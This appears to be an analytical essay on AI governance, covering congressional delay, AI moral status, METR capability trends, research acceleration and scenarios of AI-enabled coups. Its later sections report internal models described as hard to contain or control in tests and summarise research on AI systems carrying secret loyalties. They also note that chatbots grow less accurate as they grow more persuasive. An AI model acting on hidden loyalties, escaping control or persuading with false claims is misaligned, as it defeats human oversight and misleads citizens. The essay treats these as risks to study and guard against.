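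Conflicting interests are one obstacle to regulating AI. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive-aligned pollster Navigator Research, found that people rank AI below inflation and the economy. A legislator who ignores voters' views on AI may therefore keep their votes by talking about grocery prices, while a company that stands to lose billions from a delayed product will remember the legislators responsible. But the industry isn't united. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation".

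Trump says he resists a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. If China verifiably accepted the same limits, that objection would be much weaker, though he might have others. The public seems less torn between competition and safety. In the Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 per cent would keep safety rules even if that slowed development. Americans are more divided about working with other governments. In a Fox News poll in May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

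Weak enforcement capacity matters mostly after a law has passed. It helps explain why Europe postponed its high-risk duties, but not why Congress hasn't voted. Weak enforcement may still make people less keen on a law. In the October survey, 59 per cent of Americans did not trust the national government to act in society's best interest on data centres, although 71 per cent distrusted the big technology companies.

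Missing knowledge may be the most important of the four. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 because hardly anyone in Washington doubted the danger. If there were equally clear evidence that a particular AI model was about to cause a catastrophe, Congress might pass a bill just as quickly, despite the lobbying and the rivalry with China. At present legislators disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in September 2026 one senator was proposing a kill switch and another wanted to ban superintelligence.

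### Does "lag" hide a choice?

The delay in Congress is partly a matter of choice. Trump has said what he opposes, and congressional leaders decide which bills get a vote. Schiff asked in September whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel", but that phrase doesn't describe those choices, and calling the delay a lag makes it sound as if the law were on its way and merely slow.

Calling all of the delay a choice would be just as misleading. The MONITOR Act was one day old on 4 December, so nobody could say that Congress had rejected it. Legislators also need time to work out what a bill should contain, and some may have had no view of this one.

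Faster procedures help if legislators are slow, but if they are unwilling, somebody has to persuade them or vote them out. It may soon be easier to tell which problem applies, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and will then decide which bills come to the floor. If AI bills then pass quickly, control of the agenda was probably the main obstacle. If the president vetoes them, his opposition will be the binding constraint, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override him.

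### Do AI systems matter morally?

An AI system would have moral status if its interests counted for their own sake, as many people think an animal's do. The usual reason for thinking it had moral status would be sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or suffering.

*The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) collects findings from several surveys. In one, 67 specialists gave a median probability of 20 per cent that somebody would create "digital minds" by 2030. In another, 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public gave median estimates of 25 to 30 per cent that AI would have subjective experience by 2034. One in five American adults thinks that some AI systems are sentient, and 38 per cent would support legal rights for sentient AI.

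Experts can't yet say whether these views are right. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and colleagues assessed AI systems against several theories of consciousness and found no strong candidate for being conscious. One of those theories was global workspace theory, which holds that a mind is conscious when it broadcasts information among its specialised parts. In 2024 Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that some existing AI agents may already qualify as conscious under that theory.

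Rost's index measures how prepared 31 jurisdictions are for the possibility of sentient AI. Each jurisdiction's overall score is a weighted average of its scores out of 100 for policy, institutions, research, professional readiness, public discussion and capacity to adapt. Britain scored highest, at 49, ahead of the European Union at 46.75 and the United States at 45.25. The average was 33. Research was among the strongest categories almost everywhere, while professional readiness, which covers fields such as law and medicine, averaged only 16.5.

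The scores are rough. Language models produced them from a written rubric, and advisers to Rost's own organisation helped review them. No independent raters scored the countries blind. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50 between runs, enough to move it from "minimally prepared" to "partially prepared". Some categories also have little to do with sentience. Mexico, for example, got the highest policy score largely because its legislators had been active on AI bills in general. Rost acknowledges most of these weaknesses and calls the index preliminary.

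Even a perfect version would measure how prepared a country is, not how much its people agree. A country with excellent research institutes and well-trained lawyers could still be bitterly divided over whether anyone may delete a chatbot.

By the test, moral lag is the tighter limit. Even a parliament that could pass any law overnight would not know what to put in this one. Better science would help but probably wouldn't be enough. Most people accept that pigs feel pain but still disagree about whether to eat them. Some questions about AI have no counterpart among animals, such as whether a company that runs 100,000 copies of a sentient model for an hour and then stops has duties to one being or to 100,000. Legislators may need both knowledge and moral agreement before they can act well.

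### What should very capable AI be for?

Even if people keep control of AI, they still have to decide what it should be used for. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans also want the government to protect workers, and that most think growing the economy is highly important. But people could call every goal important, so we can't tell from their answers what they would give up. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told them he could imagine self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. If those trucks were much cheaper than he is, the government could not fully protect both his job and the growth that would come from replacing him.

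The disagreement is probably deeper between countries. In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from an online game in which players made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Players nearly everywhere preferred to save more lives, but the preference for saving the young over the old was much weaker in some regions, including much of East Asia. The players were volunteers, mostly young men, and the choices were artificial. Still, how to share the output of an economy that needs few workers is a much bigger question than whom a car should spare.

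Moral lag is again the tighter limit, although "lag" may be the wrong word for a disagreement that might never end. Free societies have never agreed on what life is for, but they have often managed by agreeing on a procedure instead. European states gradually stopped fighting over religion without deciding which church was right, and left people to choose their own. That solution only partly carries over to AI, because a country can accommodate several faiths at once but can't both automate most of its work and keep that work for people.

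Citizens would therefore have to make some of these choices together, and law can set up a process for doing so before they agree on the answers. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that American voters want to be involved. Legal lag could thus be the tighter limit on setting up that process, even while moral lag limits the choice of goals.

### Can good law come before moral agreement?

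People who want to legislate early can point out that waiting for agreement leaves the decision to whoever already controls the technology. Law can also help to form that agreement. The US Supreme Court was able to strike down bans on interracial marriage in 1967 without waiting for most Americans to approve of such marriages. Gallup put approval at 20 per cent the following year and at 94 per cent in 2021, though it might have risen without the ruling.

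The human embryo is a closer parallel to AI's moral status. In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. People disagreed profoundly about what an embryo was owed, and still do, but Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. It gave researchers a clear rule, and many other countries adopted it. The limit also restricted little research at first, because until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for nearly that long.

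The case for waiting is that people may evade or repeal a law they don't believe in, as Americans did with Prohibition. A law that lasts may also preserve a mistake. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. That may be sensible, since it stops a company from blaming its software for harm the company caused. But if AI systems turned out to suffer, they could not vote to change the law, and their owners would have a strong incentive to keep it. The opposite mistake could be more dangerous, because a legislature that gave strong rights to systems that feel nothing might make it illegal to shut down a harmful one.

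This argument is weak against safety rules for dangerous models, because most people already want such rules and legislators can revise the details. It is much stronger against any permanent answer about moral status.

Provisional measures are easier to defend. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 set up a committee to report on whether government policy takes proper account of animals' welfare. Ministers must respond to its reports but don't have to follow them. A similar committee for AI could begin work before anyone had decided whether a machine can suffer. Legislators could also require developers to keep the weights of models they retire. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. If people later decided that retired models had mattered, they could still help them. Otherwise, developers would have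 lost only the cost of storing the files and guarding them against theft.

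## What happens when AI speeds up both technology and the people who direct it?

Provisional rules help only if people replace them before events settle the question. How long they have depends on how fast AI improves, how fast it changes the rest of society and how fast the people who control it can act. Researchers have measured AI's progress much better than its effects.

### How fast AI is improving

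METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the task length at which it estimates an AI model would succeed half the time. To measure task length, METR hires skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR hires are new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a skilled newcomer could do in two hours.

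Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace that is only about four months of progress.

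It is less clear that the trend extends to work that a computer can't mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. An eight-hour estimate from the benchmark would therefore correspond to about 15 minutes of real work at OpenAI. But real work includes some tasks that nobody could finish, which shortens the measured task lengths however good the model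 is.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The main evidence METR could publish is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and that METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

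If the pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on both the computing power used to train it and the training methods. Growth in computing power hasn't sped up in the same way, so the methods must be improving two to three times faster than before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments, which need chips. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally and progress rises with the square root of the researchers' work, so that work has to grow by a factor of four to nine (2² to 3²). The easiest discoveries have also already been made, which brings her estimate to about ten. She compares this to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

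Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12, but people are poor judges of this. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools are far better now, and METR has begun to test them without relying on anyone's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants, randomly assigned to one of two Anthropic models, tried to make a program run faster. Participants with the newer model got as far in 4.4 hours as those with the older one did in eight. The difference is large, but the pilot covered only one task.

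In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure that progress will then keep accelerating. The speed-up so far rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any large gain, but the shortage could still slow progress later.

### From one company to the rest of the world

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. AI's capacity for research grows far faster, because each year developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power for training, find methods that make that computing power about three times as effective, and gain about another factor of three from improvements after training.

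Suppose, for illustration, that human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does one, and that AI's output grows tenfold each year. AI would hardly matter in the first year. Two years later it would do as much as all the humans, and a year after that, ten times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to be uneven, with mathematics and software moving fastest and drug development held back by slow experiments.

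They also explain why the unevenness matters. If every process in history ran ten times as fast, the same things would happen sooner and nothing else would change. But people can't think ten times as fast, so a tenfold speedup in technology would be like living through a century of technical change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In a tenfold version of the twentieth century, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev.

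The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower pace. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat the invention of methods, the building of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy as separate stages, and expect the last to take decades. Factory owners gained little from electricity, for example, until they had rebuilt their factories around it. They also distinguish having used AI from depending on it. One survey found that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

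The share of American employees who use AI at work has doubled since 2023, to 40 per cent, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). But the effects on the economy are still hard to find. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. They think America's recent rise in productivity began too early for AI to explain much of it.

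The economist Jason Furman reaches a similar view in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He estimates that building data centres has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, although companies now spend about $840 billion a year on them and their equipment. Most of that equipment is imported. Including the stock-market boom raises the estimate to 0.6 per cent. These figures cover spending rather than what people achieve with AI, but Furman also calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

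Both sides can accept these numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that weak productivity figures could mean that AI is spreading slowly or that firms are still paying for changes that will benefit them later. This year's GDP also can't refute MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, because they are writing about AI that can replace human researchers, which does not exist yet.

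Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about places such as hospitals, where someone has to approve a product, buy it, train the staff and take the blame if it fails. Their argument is weakest for AI companies' own research, because a developer can use a new model on the day it finishes training. A few companies could therefore change very fast while most people's working lives stay much the same.

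### Three predictions

We can work out what Ogburn's, Marchant's and Collingridge's accounts each imply if change speeds up, though none of the three made numerical predictions about AI. The numbers below are illustrations, except for the 3.6-month doubling time.

To illustrate cultural lag, suppose that ten changes a year call for a new law or custom, and society adjusts to eight of them. The backlog grows by two a year and reaches ten after five years. If AI raises the number of changes to 100 a year and helps society adjust twice as fast, society adjusts to 16 of them and the backlog grows by 84 a year.

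| Changes a year | Adjustments a year | Backlog after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 100 | 16 | 420 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 |
| 100 | 98 | 10 |

In the third row, society adjusts ten times as fast as before, which matches the increase in changes, but the backlog is still ten times as large because five years now contain as much change as fifty did. To keep the backlog at ten, society would have to adjust more than twelve times as fast as before.

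The calculation assumes that every change counts equally and needs its own adjustment. But one general rule can deal with many changes at once, as the law of fraud does. The figure of 100 changes a year may also be far too high if AI spreads slowly.

Researchers could test the prediction by listing a few hundred practices that AI might upset, such as homework, job applications and the use of recordings as court evidence. They would first write down what the present rule for each practice is meant to achieve, then check every year whether it still does. If AI changed many more of these practices each year and the number of failing rules didn't grow, the prediction would be wrong.

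The pacing problem can be put in numbers. If a legislature takes three years to pass a law, roughly as long as the EU took over the AI Act, the time horizon would double ten times in that period, a 1,024-fold increase. Models that could do one-hour tasks when work on the bill began could do tasks of about six months by the time it passed. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the time horizon doubled every six months, the increase would be only 64-fold. Nobody knows whether the trend will last another three years either. Ten more doublings from today's 27 hours would reach about 14 years of full-time work, and it would be impractical for METR to pay people to do tasks that long for comparison.

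As with Bennett Moses's computer chip, a thousandfold increase in task length doesn't mean a thousandfold increase in legal problems or social effects. A law against selling medical advice from a chatbot posing as a doctor would work whether the model could handle tasks an hour long or a year long. But a law that exempted AI agents from supervision on any job lasting less than an hour would be outdated by the time it applied, because an agent could then do far more in an hour.

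The pacing problem therefore predicts trouble mainly for laws written around what AI can do at the time. Lawyers could test this by checking, on the day each new AI law takes effect, whether its definitions and duties suit the most capable models then in use. If most of the laws did suit those models, despite having taken years to write, the prediction would be wrong.

For the Collingridge dilemma, suppose that the control window, when people know about a harm and can still feasibly change the technology, lasts ten years, and that a decision takes three. If AI shortens the window by a factor *s*, it lasts 10/*s* years, which is too short for a decision when *s* exceeds about 3.3. If AI also makes decisions *d* times as fast, the window is too short when *s*/*d* exceeds about 3.3. AI could therefore shorten the window a great deal and still leave people time to decide, if it also sped up decisions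 enough.

This calculation may be too hopeful, because it assumes that AI shortens both the time before a harm appears and the time before change becomes too expensive. Suppose again that there are ten years to act, with a harm appearing in year five and change becoming too expensive in year fifteen. If the harm is a gradual loss of skill among doctors, it may still take five years to appear while hospitals come to depend on AI twice as fast. Change then becomes too expensive after seven and a half years, and a three-year decision comes too late. In this version, control fails once *s* exceeds about 1.9. When *s* reaches three, change becomes too expensive as soon as the harm appears, and faster decisions no longer help.

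AI might also make change cheaper, since agents could do much of the work of moving an organisation from one system to another. The Collingridge dilemma predicts that a technology becomes harder to change as its use spreads. That prediction would fail for AI if people kept discovering serious harms in widely used AI systems and the share they could fix at a reasonable cost did not fall.

### When a principal acts first

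In all three calculations, a technology spreads and then society responds. But a principal, such as a company or a government, can use a new model before anyone else has it. If a company can use its best model at once while everyone else needs years to adopt a weaker one, slow diffusion increases the company's advantage.

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping it internal would also leave its power with the company and give the public less chance to find out what it could do.

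Outsiders already learn about such speed-ups late. METR's view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July became public only on 5 November, 113 days later. At the current pace, the time horizon doubles in about that time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic allowed in the private version of its August report that the speed-up might already exceed a factor of two, but denied this in the public version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, so the delay probably did no harm, though it could have if the models had been more dangerous.

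If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up was already true in July, Anthropic's researchers did about three years' work in those 113 days. But their experiments still had to wait for chips, so the company made only about seven or eight months' worth of progress at its old rate. Anyone who wants to use AI to gain power quickly would face similar delays. A government could have an AI system draft 500 emergency decrees in an afternoon, but officials would still have to carry them out.

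That need for officials, soldiers and clerks is one of the oldest restraints on power. When hardline Soviet leaders tried to take control in Moscow in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this restraint by replacing the people who might refuse. They worry about three situations in particular. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone might build a secret loyalty into AI systems that a whole government later relies on. A few people in one company or agency might have exclusive access to AI that is better than anyone else's at strategy and hacking.

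Nobody has yet seized power in the way these scenarios describe. A would-be dictator would also need electricity, chips, and robots or weapons that AI could operate, and rivals might have AI almost as good. But a seizure of power doesn't fit the older accounts well. The employers Ogburn described could go on hurting workers while the law was out of date, but they couldn't use their machines to abolish the legislature. Someone who takes control of a state can prevent the adjustment from ever happening, and "lag" would then be the wrong word because the people who were supposed to catch up would no longer be in charge.

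Like the release of a model's weights, smaller actions can be irreversible. A government could use AI to identify everyone at a protest and arrest the organisers that night, before a court considered whether the search was lawful. The court might later forbid such searches, but by then the protest would be over and others would be afraid to join the next one.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and making sure that no small group has sole access to the most powerful ones. These safeguards have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, because even a good court would be too slow if it could act only after a complaint.

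OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that very capable AI must be "democratically governed" and that this takes an informed public debate. It also reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Americans elect a Congress only once between those dates, in November 2026, so voters who learn something alarming in 2027 cannot elect a different one until November 2028, after OpenAI's target date.

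Speed can also help a careful principal. A health ministry with fast AI might trace an outbreak and organise vaccinations before the disease spread, and nobody would object that it had acted before most people knew. The concern is actions that others would have stopped if they had known in time. The prediction that fast principals will escape control would be wrong if outsiders regularly learned of major internal advances within a month and could undo what a company or government had done with them. Insiders told Axios about the unreleased models, so secrets still get out, but a company that did most of its work with AI would have fewer people who could talk to reporters.

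### Which delays could AI shorten?

AI should also help society to adjust, though not equally with each of the six causes of delay that Ogburn named.

AI looks most useful where nobody has yet invented a suitable institution. An AI system could compare every country's rules on a subject in an hour, draft fifty variants and look for loopholes in each. But METR's staff have so far found no use for the tests of AI systems that models designed for them, and such tests are small examples of the institutional inventions governments need. A shortage of ideas is often not the main problem, either. Workers' compensation was working in Germany for about thirty years before most Americans got it.

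AI should partly remove mechanical obstacles, such as schedules and the number of people involved. An American agency can receive a million comments on a proposed rule, and AI can sort them in a day, but opponents of the rule can use AI to write another million. The law also fixes some schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the meeting to consider emergency approval of the first American Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. Officials have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Legislators could shorten the notice, but it exists so that outsiders have time to prepare.

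Ogburn thought institutions far from industry adapt more slowly. AI may bring some of them closer to industry, since judges and teachers now use the same tools as engineers. It is less likely to speed up change in a general philosophy such as laissez-faire, which people give up, if at all, after it has disappointed them in practice.

AI can do little about customs that can't change until something else does. If an AI tutor taught children the whole curriculum in two hours a day, schools would probably still stay open until the afternoon, because parents would still be working the same hours.

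AI may be able to talk people out of their attachment to old institutions. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which chatbots changed people's political opinions. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A government could perhaps use such a chatbot to overcome resistance to a reform, but people who changed their minds because of false claims would not have adjusted to new conditions in Ogburn's sense.

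Conflicting interests are the hardest cause to remove, though there is some evidence that AI can help people agree. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. An AI system drafted a statement that it predicted the group would support, the members criticised it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time. Their views also moved closer together, and an online citizens' assembly chosen to represent the British population produced similar results.

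The human mediators were ordinary participants, so a skilled professional might have done better. More importantly, nobody in these groups stood to lose money or a job by agreeing. A company whose product would be delayed by a bill may fully understand the other side's statement and still pay lobbyists to defeat the bill.

The history of the accident laws suggests where AI could help. The economic historians Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor argue that American states passed compensation laws in the 1910s because most employers, workers and insurers had come to expect to benefit. Employers, for instance, faced growing and unpredictable costs from lawsuits. If a law that benefited all three groups was already possible in 1895, an AI system with good data on accidents and insurance might have found it then. But if no possible law would have left employers better off, the system could only have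 helped workers predict how much opposition they would face.

Legislatures could find out how much of their delay comes from conflict if some adopted AI for research, drafting and public consultation before others. Researchers could then compare how long similar bills took in each group. If AI greatly sped up technical bills but not bills that divided powerful groups, it would have removed the easier causes of delay and left the conflict. If it sped up the divisive bills just as much, it would have helped even with conflicting interests.
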